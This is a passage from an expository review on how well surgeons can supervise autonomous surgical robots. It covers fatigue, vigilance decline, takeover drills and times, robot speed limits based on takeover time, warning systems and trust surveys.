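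## The second time-out: fatigue and attention in long robotic operations

The accuracy checks that some sinus surgeons skip depend on somebody remembering them during an operation. A scheduled pause makes forgetting less likely. Surgical teams already hold a "time-out" before the first incision to go through a safety checklist together. In *The second “time-out”*, Song, Vemana and colleagues (2013) proposed another one three to four hours into long robotic operations.

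The second time-out was proposed for teleoperated robots, and it mainly addresses the effects of long hours on patients and staff. A surgeon supervising an autonomous robot would also face the vigilance decrement, which can begin within half an hour, so a pause in the fourth hour would come much too late to prevent it.

### What the team checks

During the pause, staff turn on the room lights and look under the drapes while the robot stays in place. The patient may have spent hours at a steep head-down tilt, hidden by the robot's arms, and could have slid without anyone noticing. Staff check the padding, the straps and the position of the limbs, and look for mottled skin, which can mean that muscle is breaking down. The anaesthetist reviews trends in blood loss, urine output and vital signs. The pause is also a reminder to give another dose of antibiotics, which patients receive in only about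 one in five long operations. Nurses test the equipment and repeat the count of surgical items.

The surgeon reviews how far the operation has progressed and why it is taking so long. She can then carry on, switch to another technique, consult a colleague, take a short break or change her assistant. Song and colleagues thought that surgeons at a console were especially likely to lose track of time because they sit comfortably, away from the patient. This is plausible, since a standing surgeon notices time passing as her shoulders start to ache. But the studies that Song and colleagues cite for this measured muscle fatigue and pain, not the sense of time. Comfort also does not guarantee good work, since in two studies they cite, surgeons found robotic surgery less stressful than ordinary keyhole surgery but performed worse.

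UroToday's *NARUS 2018* (2018) summarises a talk in which Sam Bhayani, who co-wrote the proposal, described two patients injured during very long operations. One lay in the same position for nine hours of kidney surgery. When staff removed the drapes, they found damaged skin and brown urine, and the patient developed severe muscle breakdown and kidney failure. The other, who had undiagnosed glaucoma, spent seven hours tilted head-down during a prostate operation and woke up blind. A check in the fourth hour might have caught the first patient's pressure injury early. It would not have revealed the pressure in the second patient's eyes, but it might have prompted the surgeon to level the table or finish the operation another way.

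Nobody appears to have tested whether the second time-out reduces complications. Song's team introduced it as a voluntary checklist at Washington University in St. Louis. They reported that it could take as little as a few minutes and that some of the surgeons who used it liked it, but surgeons who volunteer to use a checklist are likely to approve of it. In 2018, Bhayani said that studies of its effectiveness were still under way, and no results appear to have been published since.

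There is little evidence on checklists in robotic surgery. *Employing the Aviation Model to Reduce Errors in Robotic Gynecological Surgery* (2024) covers eleven relevant studies, only one of which assessed checklists. Many operating-room teams have no standard way of checking a patient's position during surgery, according to *4 Ways to Improve Intra-op Patient Safety with Positioning Assessments*, an article from AORN, an American nurses' association.

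### Sleep loss, late operations and interruptions

Researchers have found the clearest effects of fatigue in simulators. *A well-rested scalpel* (2025) reports that technical performance falls by 11% to 32% after sleep deprivation, with junior surgeons more affected than senior ones. Harm to patients is harder to find. *Impact of acute sleep deprivation on laparoscopic performance* cites a review by Reijmerink and colleagues of 24 simulator studies and 110 studies of real operations. Lack of sleep had negative effects in about half of the simulator studies and a third of the others.

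Even the studies that found harm typically found it in only a few of the outcomes they measured, and some of those differences may be due to chance. A meta-analysis cited in *Healthcare workers’ sustainable employability in relation to quality of care* found no significant difference in deaths or complications between patients of sleep-deprived and rested surgeons.

Tired surgeons may compensate by working more carefully, and their colleagues may catch some of their mistakes. Deaths and major complications are also too crude a measure to reveal a small decline in skill. None of this is very reassuring for supervised autonomy, where the surgeon is supposed to catch the mistakes and needs attention and judgement most. According to *A well-rested scalpel*, sleep loss impairs attention, decision-making and multitasking, while simple working memory may remain intact.

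Studies of the time of day also conflict. *Impact of surgeon work duration prior to distal pancreatectomy on perioperative outcomes* cites research in which doctors found precancerous growths in fewer patients during afternoon colonoscopies than morning ones. General and vascular operations that began between 4 and 6 p.m. had more complications than earlier ones. In other studies, the starting time made no measurable difference to major pancreatic operations, liver operations or keyhole bowel surgery.

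Of all these procedures, colonoscopy most resembles supervising a surgical robot, because the doctor searches live video for something that may not be there. Starting time is only a rough guide to fatigue, because a surgeon may begin her first operation at 4 p.m. Late operations may also involve sicker patients. Comparing long operations with short ones has a similar problem, because difficult operations take longer and go wrong more often even when the surgeon is fresh.

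In *Intraoperative dynamics of workflow disruptions and surgeons' technical performance failures*, Koch, Kullmann and colleagues (2021) found no sign that interruptions caused errors. Eleven surgeons injected cement into a fractured vertebra in a simulated operating room, with members of the research team playing the nurse and anaesthetist. The researchers counted 114 disruptions, such as ringing phones and faulty equipment, and 53 errors in which an instrument entered tissue or bone it should have avoided. These errors were no more likely in the minute after a disruption than at other times (odds ratio 1.03).

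The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 2.30, so disruptions could have halved the odds of an error or doubled them. The disruptions were also mostly mild, lasting 13 seconds on average, and 71 of them came from the simulation itself, for instance when a surgeon asked how it worked.

Interruptions in real robotic operations are more troublesome. Simonson, Corpin and Steele (2025) observed 75 operations for *Miscommunication associated with flow disruptions in the robotic operating room*. Miscommunication occurred up to three times an hour, sometimes with near misses, and surgeons often leaned out of the console to clarify a message. An autonomous robot, unlike a teleoperated one, would keep working while its supervisor turned away to talk, so she could miss the needle going through the wrong layer.

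### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft watched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to stay alert, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and Bainbridge later took her half-hour limit on effective watching from his experiments.

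Mackworth built a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. A pointer moved around a dial in small, regular jumps, and participants had to report the occasional double jump. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments by other researchers, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. The decline can begin within five minutes on demanding tasks, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*.

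Psychologists still disagree about the cause. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of proposed explanations, many based on signal detection theory. People may become less able to tell a signal from normal activity, which would lower their sensitivity (d′), the measure applied earlier to surgeons judging incision overlays. They may instead want stronger evidence before they report anything, or they may look away or think about something else.

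Experiments up to the 1970s mostly found that people became stricter about what they reported. Sensitivity seemed to fall mainly when events came every 2.5 seconds or faster and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. A later analysis of 138 experimental conditions found more widespread losses of sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for the decline, and they give motivation and mind wandering more weight than older accounts did.

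Surgical robots work slowly, so a supervisor would probably still be able to recognise a bad stitch. The greater danger is that she would dismiss a doubtful one or be thinking about something else when it appeared.

Faults that stay visible should be easier to catch than brief ones. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time if the signal stays in view. A slack stitch remains on the screen until somebody notices it, but a needle that catches only one layer of bowel may be visible for a second or two, more like Mackworth's double jump.

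An operation is also more varied than a clock face. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* notes that much of the research on vigilance uses tightly controlled laboratory tasks. In the 1960s, researchers had people monitor complicated displays with 6 to 36 sources of signals for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed signals throughout. A surgeon might likewise find a robot interesting enough to watch for hours and still overlook some of its mistakes.

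### Surgeons who only watch

No published experiment appears to have measured how surgeons' ability to detect an autonomous robot's faults changes the longer they watch. The closest evidence is an experiment by Hughes-Hallett and colleagues, described in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), in which 73 surgeons and trainees watched a recorded operation. Of these, 39 had to count the movements of two instruments and 34 had no particular task. A swab was visible at the edge of the picture and a suture near the centre. About 90% of each group noticed the suture, but only 3 of those counting (8%) noticed the swab, compared with 16 of those who simply watched (47%).

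A supervisor who follows the robot's instruments closely could therefore miss bleeding at the edge of the picture. Having no other task would help her, but about half of the viewers with no task also missed the swab. The experiment tested whether people notice something unexpected, but did not measure whether their attention declines over time. A supervising surgeon would at least know to look for faults, so she should be more likely to notice them.

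*Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human-Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (2024) comes closer to autonomous surgery. It describes a test of a system that divides control between person and robot according to the person's visual attention. Participants used a robot to drill a 3 cm hole in artificial bone, and for 20 seconds they had to solve arithmetic problems on another screen. The test shows how the system responds when an operator is distracted, but a supervisor's attention may lapse without a distraction, and after a much longer wait.

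### A failure once in 40 operations

Suppose a robot fails once in every 200 subtasks and performs five subtasks per operation. The chance of at least one failure in an operation is 1 − (199/200)⁵, or about 2.5%, so a supervisor would see a failure in about one of every 40 operations. About 37% of supervisors would see no failure in their first 40 operations, and about 8% would see none in their first 100.

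If the robot works for an hour in each operation, it fails about once in every 40 hours that the supervisor watches. Klein and Feltmate reproduce results from three laboratories in which people still missed many signals that came about 30 times an hour, or 1,200 times as often as the robot's failures.

People also detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare. In an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, participants looked at rows of discs and reported any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc varied from 2% to 36%. When such rows were rarer, participants detected a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they were more reluctant to report anything. The robot in this example fails in 0.5% of subtasks, well below the lowest rate in that experiment.

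Signal detection theory shows how much this reluctance could matter. Suppose the supervisor judges the robot with a d′ of 2, far better than the 0.47 of the surgeons judging overlays in the incision experiment. If she set her threshold midway between the two bell curves, she would catch 84% of failures but also stop the robot during 16% of its successful subtasks, or about 32 needless stops in 40 operations. Few surgeons would tolerate that for long. If she raised her threshold until she stopped only 1% of successful subtasks, she would make about two needless stops over the same 40 operations but catch only 37% of failures.

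Her knowledge and eyesight would be as good as before. She would be unlikely to discover the change, because she would need several hundred operations to see even ten failures, and she would not know about all the ones she missed.

A more reliable robot would still be better for patients. With a supervisor who catches 37% of failures, this robot would have an uncaught failure about once in 64 operations. A robot that failed a tenth as often would have one about once in 400 operations, even if its supervisor caught nothing. But a hospital could not then count the supervisor as a second layer of protection.

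### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline in detection. Urging people to pay special attention did not help. Much shorter breaks may be enough. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of responses.

Such breaks are easy to arrange with a robot that works one subtask at a time, because it can hold still after each one while the surgeon rests her eyes. Half a minute after each of five subtasks would add only two and a half minutes to an operation. The best interval for surgery is unknown, because the laboratory experiments used lights and pointers. A team also can't take a scheduled break while a patient is bleeding. Breaks don't change what the surgeon expects either, since even when rested she knows that the robot almost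 never fails.

Rotation gives each supervisor a longer rest. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which soldiers became slower to detect targets during three hours of simulated sentry duty. The researchers suggested limiting such duty to an hour or less. A replacement would be particularly useful for a surgeon who had slept badly. In a simulated radar task, detections fell from 100% to 70% as time awake rose from 6 to 66 hours.

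However, a surgeon who takes over supervision partway through has not seen the anatomy or the robot's earlier corrections and, like Bainbridge's plant operators, would need time to get a feel for the process. The two surgeons would probably have to overlap for several minutes, and the handover should not coincide with a risky step. Both would need to be able to finish the operation by hand. Sharing the work also makes failures even rarer for each surgeon. If two surgeons each watched half of every operation, each would meet a failure while supervising only about once in 80 operations.

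Rotation therefore makes most sense for long operations with hours of autonomous work. When the robot works autonomously for only 20 minutes, a second surgeon would be an expensive way to prevent a modest decline, and short breaks would be a better first step.

### Alerts and practice with frequent failures

An alert could spare the surgeon the task of finding every fault by eye. *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption* cites evidence that people perform better when signals are more noticeable or when designers add warnings. But a useful alarm is hard to build when failures are rare. If an alarm detected 95% of failures and sounded during 5% of successful subtasks, it would give about ten false alarms for every real one. To limit false alarms to one per failure, it could sound during no more than about one in 200 successful subtasks.

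A robot could also ask for help when it is unsure. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), people supervised a robot that collected objects while they performed a separate tracking task. Their trust ratings averaged 7.37 after the robot succeeded, 7.03 after it asked for help and 6.6 after it failed. Asking for help seems to reduce trust only slightly, so designers need not avoid it for that reason. Surgeons still need to watch the robot, because if it mistakes the bile duct for another tube, it may not detect any uncertainty and so may not ask for help.

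Keeping the evidence on the screen for longer would help the surgeon catch faults that the robot does not recognise. The robot could hold a clip open around a duct, or show both sides of a stitch, until she approved the next step. STAR already waits for its operator before firing the needle. Approving steps would also give the surgeon something to do, though she might do it out of habit, since 199 out of 200 would be fine. An alert or a pause only gives her the chance to act, and she may still be unable to take over in time.

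Practice could counteract the expectation that nothing will go wrong. In several vigilance experiments, people who had first trained with frequent signals later detected more signals than people who had trained with rare ones, even when signals were rare in the test. Mackworth found that feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in detection over time. Surgeons could therefore practise on recordings in which the robot often fails, and learn after each one what they had missed. They would probably need to repeat the practice regularly, because the experiments do not show that the benefit lasts through months of operations without a robot error.

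## Emergency drills: how fast a team can take over from a robot

Practice also helps a team respond faster once somebody has noticed a problem. Hospitals with teleoperated robots rehearse emergencies in which staff have to stop operating and remove the machine, and several research groups have timed these drills. The results show how quickly people can act, but they are little help in estimating how long a surgeon would take to realise that an autonomous robot had gone wrong.

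### Starting CPR with a robot attached

If a patient's heart stops during robotic surgery, nobody can safely press on the chest while instruments are inside the body. The team must first withdraw them and detach the robot's arms from the patient, which is called undocking. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026) timed six teams in Dresden as they did this and began cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Three teams used a da Vinci robot and three used Medtronic's Hugo.

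Each team had a senior surgeon, a surgical assistant, two surgical nurses, an anaesthetist and an anaesthesia nurse. They worked in their normal operating rooms on a manikin hidden under drapes, with the table tilted steeply head-down and the lights off. The monitor showed nothing worse than a few extra heartbeats for four or five minutes, then ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping.

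After the first run, the teams discussed what had happened and received a flowchart with five steps: announce the emergency, turn on the lights, call for help, undock the robot and reposition the table. They repeated the drill the same day, and again without notice three to five months later.

| Average time in seconds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest to start of undocking | 18.5 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
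| Undocking itself | 29.7 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| Cardiac arrest to start of CPR | 58.2 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| Cardiac arrest to defibrillation | 102.2 | 91.3 | 72.8 |

The teams started CPR much sooner, although they got no faster at removing the robot. They seem to have saved time by organising themselves better. In the first round, a third of the teams turned on the lights and a third announced the emergency properly. In the third round, all of them turned on the lights and 83% announced the emergency properly. The teams also started undocking earlier, but this result is less certain than the overall gain, because the difference was significant between the first and third rounds (p = 0.02) but not across all three (p = 0.57).

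Undocking took 20.8 seconds with da Vinci and 41.0 with Hugo, but CPR began after a similar time, 48.0 seconds with da Vinci and 43.2 with Hugo. In five of the nine Hugo runs, somebody started chest compressions when the instruments were out but one or two arms were still attached. The researchers still recommend undocking completely first, because a team can easily see that a robot is clear of the patient but may overlook an instrument left inside.

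Earlier drills had similar results. Hübler and colleagues cite one by Patki in which the time to CPR fell from 101 to 48 seconds, and one by Huser in which it fell from 71 to 25. But the Dresden study had no comparison group, and every round used the same scenario, so some of the gain probably came from repetition. The manikin also made the work easier. In an earlier study, the same staff took 4.0 minutes to undock da Vinci from real patients and 5.6 minutes to undock Hugo, although they were not in a hurry.

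Teams started CPR within the recommended two minutes in every run, with the slowest start at 106 seconds. That limit suits a cardiac arrest, but a surgeon taking over from a robot that is about to cut an artery has far less time.

### Converting to open surgery and fixing a faulty robot

Sometimes a surgeon has to stop using the robot, open the patient's body and finish by hand, for instance because of heavy bleeding. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* (Mahendran, Turpin and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Zattoni and colleagues that simulated this emergency conversion 20 times during robotic prostate surgery. After the first simulation, the team clarified leadership and roles, taught staff the procedure and rearranged the room. The time to convert fell by 55.2%.

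That percentage does not show whether the final time was good enough. Reductions from ten minutes to four and a half and from two minutes to under one are both about 55%, but the patient would lose very different amounts of blood.

In this simulation, slower conversions also had more errors. The number of errors accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in conversion time (R² = 0.67). Missing or out-of-order steps were involved in 70% of errors, and collisions between people or equipment and loss of sterility in 50%, so some errors involved both. The errors probably caused much of the delay, since a nurse who brings the wrong instrument, for example, has to go back for another.

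Mahendran and colleagues also describe an emergency undocking curriculum developed by Melnyk and colleagues. Fifteen participants had to activate an undocking protocol in a realistic simulation. The researchers measured the time to undock and the surgeons' electrodermal activity (how well the skin conducts electricity, which is a sign of stress). By the end, the surgeons knew more about emergency undocking, felt more confident, made fewer mistakes and decided what to do sooner. Faster decisions would help in any takeover, but these participants already knew about the emergency they were responding to.

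Few of these drills simulate bleeding. A curriculum by Al Jamal and colleagues included one scenario with bleeding in the pelvis and another with carbon dioxide entering the bloodstream. Its six participants were assessed on communication, leadership and decision-making. At first, trainees rated themselves lower than expert observers did, but six months later the two sets of ratings agreed. This suggests that the trainees had learned to judge their own performance, but it does not show how quickly they could control a bleeding vessel.

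A less dramatic kind of takeover begins when the robot malfunctions. Desir, Gopal and colleagues (*Robotic Malfunction Checklist*, 2025) used operating-room recordings and service records to find the most frequent faults of the da Vinci Xi, then wrote a checklist for fixing them. In a randomised trial, 31 trainee and senior surgeons dealt with simulated faults either with the checklist or in the conventional way. Surgeons with the checklist resolved the third fault 43% faster. They also reported lower workload on most of the NASA-TLX scales and more confidence in handling malfunctions in real operations.

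With about 15 people in each group, the true benefit could be much larger or smaller than 43%, but random assignment makes this better evidence than the drills without a comparison group, where people may have improved because they had done the task before. The checklist helps once the team knows that the robot has a fault. If an autonomous robot were running normally but placing a clip on the wrong tube, nobody would have a reason to use the checklist.

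These drills mostly measure how quickly a team acts once it has noticed a problem, because they all start with an emergency that is hard to mistake for anything else. In Dresden, the anaesthetist was already watching the monitor when the heart rhythm collapsed, so the team spent very little of the time before undocking looking for the problem. A supervising surgeon would have to notice a misplaced needle among hundreds of normal movements, and people often miss rare events.

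### Robots that ask a person to take over

No published experiment appears to have timed surgeons as they took back a subtask from an autonomous robot. One study in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* found that a surgeon and a robot coordinated handovers effectively, but this finding does not measure how long the surgeon needed to regain control.

*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest surgical test. A research version of the da Vinci robot pulled pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape. Five neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, each calculated the next movement, and the robot followed their average. In successful attempts, the networks' disagreement usually fell sharply after the first movement. If it did not fall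 enough, the robot stopped and signalled for a person to finish the task by teleoperation.

Without help, the robot would have failed in 21 of 40 trials. When it used disagreement about position as its warning sign, it requested help in 19 of those 21 trials and raised four false alarms in the other 19. The researchers report a 95% success rate for the person and robot together, counting every takeover as a success. They did not report how long any takeover lasted.

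They also considered what false alarms cost. A needless request can distract a surgeon from something more important, so they chose to minimise

missed failures + (chance that a false alarm causes a failure elsewhere × number of false alarms)

In their results, adding disagreement about rotation as a second warning sign reduced missed failures from two to one but raised false alarms from four to nine. By this formula, the second sign is worthwhile if fewer than one in five false alarms causes a failure elsewhere. That seems likely for a surgeon with one patient and one robot, but perhaps not for someone supervising several robots at once.

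*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) timed the physical part of a takeover in an industrial experiment. An experienced operator took 3 to 10 seconds across 20 trials to stop a robot and take control through a hand-held device that transmits force. The researchers say that automatically aligning the device with the robot's tool would shorten this time. One trial failed because the robot's arm hit itself without the operator noticing. A surgeon might face a similar delay if the console's handles no longer matched the position of the robot's instruments.

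In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) attached a steering wheel to the hand controls of a da Vinci surgeon's console and recruited 15 drivers. While a simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds, the drivers typed a text message with their heads outside the console, where they could not see the road. An alarm sounded three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. In half the scenarios, the pedestrian was safely on the pavement.

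Drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to first move the controls in runs without a collision and 2.8 seconds in runs with one, so takeover speed was almost no help in predicting who would crash. Drivers who could answer more questions about the scene had fewer collisions in the last two of the four scenarios, although the link across all four was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.078). Practice improved drivers' awareness but not their takeover time. Moving the controls quickly may also be of little use to a surgeon who does not yet understand what the robot was doing.

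### Planned handovers in cars

Researchers have studied takeover far more thoroughly in cars. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) summarises a simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, in which 26 people took control of an automated car at 70 mph when prompted, in non-emergency conditions. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower when they had been busy with another task. Stanton argued that designers should allow for the whole range rather than the average.

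*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 papers on drivers taking over from automated vehicles. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the steering wheel. In one analysis of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a minority take much longer, so a system that allows only the average time will give many people too little time to take over.

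Regaining safe control takes longer than making the first input. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, drivers with no other task put a hand on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds but needed about 4.2 seconds to bring the car back to a safe position. Drivers who had been doing something else took 1.9 to 2.6 seconds to touch the wheel and needed at least half a second longer than the first group to reach a safe position. Reading the news delayed them more than watching a video did.

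Taking over may be hard partly because the surgeon has to coordinate her eyes and hands again. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people who took over from automatic steering drove less steadily around an obstacle than people who had been steering all along. A surgeon normally sees the tissue respond to each movement of her hands. After several minutes of watching the robot, she might need a few careful movements before she could reliably judge how hard the instrument was pulling.

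### Failures without a warning

A robot can't alert the surgeon to an error it hasn't detected. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied the equivalent problem in a driving simulator. An automated car followed a bend until its steering developed a constant error and it began to drift. No alarm sounded, so drivers had to notice the drift themselves and take control by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

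The researchers varied the size of the error, and so how soon the car would leave the road if nobody acted. On average, the time still left when the driver took over followed a simple rule:

time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × time from failure to leaving the road (in seconds)

When a failure would take the car off the road in 4.7 seconds, drivers took 2.7 seconds to respond, leaving about 2.0 seconds. For each additional second available, they responded 0.64 seconds later. Drivers therefore took longer to notice subtle failures but had more time left when they took over. If surgeons behave the same way, they will take longer to respond to an instrument that drifts slowly than to one that jumps, and estimates of takeover time based on obvious failures will be too short for subtle ones.

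A listening task reduced the margin by about 0.1 seconds and probably made responses more variable. Even without the task, a driver's responses varied more from trial to trial than average responses varied between drivers. Choosing the fastest surgeons to supervise robots would therefore not eliminate slow responses.

The drivers left the road in only nine trials, or 0.25%. But they were expecting trouble, because each trial lasted just 15 seconds and included a steering error, though some errors were negligible. The researchers' model predicts many unsafe outcomes in plausible real failures. A surgeon who had not seen the robot fail in 40 operations would probably respond more slowly than these drivers.

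People may also notice a failure without acting on it at once. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a mobile robot and decided when to step in. Novices intervened earliest, in response to clear signs such as the robot stalling near a wall. Experienced users waited until closer to the point of failure because they knew the robot often solved such problems itself. Waiting avoids needless interventions, but it is risky, and surgeons who often see SRT-H correct itself could pick up the same habit.

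The driving figures are only a rough guide to surgery. Drivers have years of practice with a wheel and a brake, and braking is usually a reasonable first response. A surgeon has to control two or more instruments in three dimensions, in tissue that the robot has already moved, and sometimes the right response is to keep holding it. But many of the drivers were reading or typing, whereas a supervising surgeon should be watching. Robots also move much more slowly than cars, which may give the surgeon more time to take over.

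### How fast a robot can safely move

How much time she has depends on the distance between the instrument and whatever it must not touch, and on how quickly that gap is closing. To leave enough time for a takeover, the robot has to obey a speed limit:

maximum safe speed = distance to the structure ÷ takeover time

If the tip of a cutting tool is 3 mm from an artery and the surgeon needs 2 seconds to take over, the robot can move towards the artery at no more than 1.5 mm per second. The 2 seconds must cover everything from the first wrong movement to the moment the surgeon stops or redirects the tool.

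Reaction time alone is far too optimistic. *MiDAS* (2026) cites studies in which surgeons reacted to a simple signal in about 0.32 seconds, and in 0.4 to 0.9 seconds while also performing a robotic task. These surgeons knew what to respond to and how. The table shows how the speed limit at 3 mm changes with the time a designer uses.

| Takeover time | Where the time comes from | Maximum speed at 3 mm |
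|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | Slow end of surgeons' reactions during robotic tasks | 3.3 mm/s |
| 2 s | Worked example | 1.5 mm/s |
| 2.7 s | Average in the review of driving studies | 1.1 mm/s |
| 10 s | Slowest takeover of the bolting robot | 0.3 mm/s |
| 25.7 s | Slowest planned handover in the Southampton experiment | 0.12 mm/s |

Uncertainty about the distance lowers the speed limit further. If the robot's tracking could be wrong by 2 mm, the artery might be only 1 mm away, and the limit for a 2-second takeover would fall from 1.5 to 0.5 mm per second. Tissue movement also counts. If breathing pushed the artery towards the tool at 1.5 mm per second, the tool would have to stay still to keep within the original limit.

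Liang and colleagues recommend adding a buffer to the takeover time so that people can steady the vehicle after they resume control. In the driving studies they compared, takeover times averaged 2.65 seconds and the suggested buffers averaged another 6.00 seconds. With the same 3 mm gap, the total of 8.65 seconds would limit the robot to about 0.35 mm per second.

A robot would not need to move that slowly all the time. The speed limit is ten times higher at 30 mm from the artery than at 3 mm. If the robot continually adjusted its speed so that the surgeon always had 2 seconds before it could reach the artery, it would take about 4.6 seconds (2 × the natural logarithm of 10) to move from 30 mm to 3 mm away. Leaving the surgeon 8.65 seconds would increase this to about 20 seconds. That delay is tolerable for an occasional approach to an artery but would add up over hundreds of stitches.

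The formula doesn't help when the instrument has to touch the structure. A clip applier must close around the duct, so the distance is zero and the surgeon would have no time to take over, however slowly the robot moved. The robot would have to wait for the surgeon's approval before closing the clip.

### When an automatic stop is needed

An automatic stop is necessary when the robot could reach a delicate structure before nearly every surgeon has had time to intervene. At 10 mm per second, a tool 3 mm from an artery reaches it in 0.3 seconds, which is less than a surgeon's simple reaction time. If an automatic system detected the danger and stopped the tool within 0.1 seconds, the tool would travel no more than 1 mm. At 1 mm per second, the surgeon would have 3 seconds. That is longer than the average takeover time in an automated car, but many drivers take longer.

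The stop has to rely on something other than the information that caused the robot's error, or it will repeat that error. False stops are also a problem, as they were with the drill stop in ear surgery, so designers can't just make the stop very sensitive.

Stopping can also be unsafe, because a cut vessel keeps bleeding. Suppose a patient is losing 200 ml of blood a minute. In the 21 seconds that the Dresden teams needed to undock da Vinci, the patient would lose about 70 ml, which most adults could easily tolerate. During a ten-minute conversion to open surgery, the patient would lose 2 litres, or about 40% of an average adult's blood.

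The right response also depends on what each instrument is doing. A cutting tool should stop at once. A gripper squeezing a bleeding vessel should keep squeezing, and pulling it out to undock the robot could make the bleeding worse. The camera should stay on the wound, and suction may have to continue so the surgeon can see. A single emergency button that freezes or releases every arm would therefore work poorly during bleeding. A better design would have the robot stop cutting, hold its grip and let the surgeon take over one instrument at a time.

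Existing drills don't show whether a team could take over from an autonomous robot in an emergency. Hübler and colleagues did not test bleeding or conversion to open surgery, and they point out that the surgeon, rather than the anaesthetist, would have to lead the response to these. With an autonomous robot, the surgeon would be directing everyone else while trying to understand the robot's mistake and regain control of its instruments.

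### How early warnings change the time budget

A warning before the dangerous movement begins lets part of the takeover happen in advance. For warnings shorter than the takeover time, the speed limit becomes:

maximum safe speed = distance to the structure ÷ (takeover time − warning time)

With a 3 mm gap and a 2-second takeover, a one-second warning would double the speed limit from 1.5 to 3 mm per second. With a warning of two seconds or more, the surgeon would already be in control when the movement was due to start. This assumes she responds at once and the warning makes clear what is about to go wrong.

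Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh (2019), in *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery*, measured how much warning software could give. Five people without surgical-robot experience moved small blocks with a research robot, as a stand-in for removing damaged tissue. The software learned from their successful attempts how far the instrument normally moved and how wide its gripper opened in each part of the task. The researchers then added faults to the recorded movements and had the robot carry out the altered movements.

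The software predicted all six times that a fault made the robot drop its block, warning 14.4 seconds before the drop on average, and raised two false alarms in ten harmless runs. It also predicted all ten harmful sudden jumps, but only 1.7 seconds ahead, and raised false alarms in seven of ten harmless runs. With looser limits, it raised no false alarms for jumps but missed every harmful one.

A warning of fourteen seconds would be enough for most of the takeovers in the driving studies. A warning of 1.7 seconds is shorter than the average takeover, so the robot would have to respond to sudden jumps itself. The experiment did not test how people respond to the alarms. Real tissue also varies more than blocks do, so surgeons might get less notice or more false alarms.

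Some cars already on the road warn the driver too late to be of much use. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two such vehicles, which asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

Warnings can also come too early. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites research in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. Liang and colleagues found that results improve with more notice up to a point and then get worse, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. A surgeon who heard a warning 14 seconds before a robot dropped a needle might look at the screen, see the needle held normally, and let the robot carry on. To prevent this, the warning would have to specify what to check, such as whether the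 gripper had opened wider than usual.

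## Surveys on what surgeons and patients would hand to a robot

How a surgeon responds to a warning depends partly on how much she trusts the robot. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, and several teams have also asked surgeons and patients what they would hand to a robot during an operation. Few respondents can have seen a robot operate on soft tissue by itself, so their answers reflect expectations more than experience.

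### Trust, willingness to delegate and reliance

*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* describes trust in automation as an attitude that affects how far people rely on a machine. A surgeon trusts a suturing robot if she believes it will place the next stitch correctly. She is willing to delegate the stitch if she would let the robot place it. Her reliance is what she does while the robot sews, such as checking every pass of the needle or looking away.

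A surgeon may trust a robot but refuse to delegate to it because she expects, probably correctly, to be blamed if it fails. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* cites a survey with more than 10,900 responses in which people blamed the surgeon for harm caused by a fully autonomous robot, even when the surgeon had no role in the decision. A surgeon may also rely on a robot she doesn't fully trust because she is busy with something else. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) therefore treats trust and reliance as separate measures.

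Asking surgeons what they intend to do is a poor substitute for measuring how much they rely on a system. Few surgeons in the German navigation survey expected to follow the system against their own judgement, but surgeons in the incision experiment accepted most of the wrong overlays. Some of the surgeons in the experiment may have had no firm view of their own to go against.

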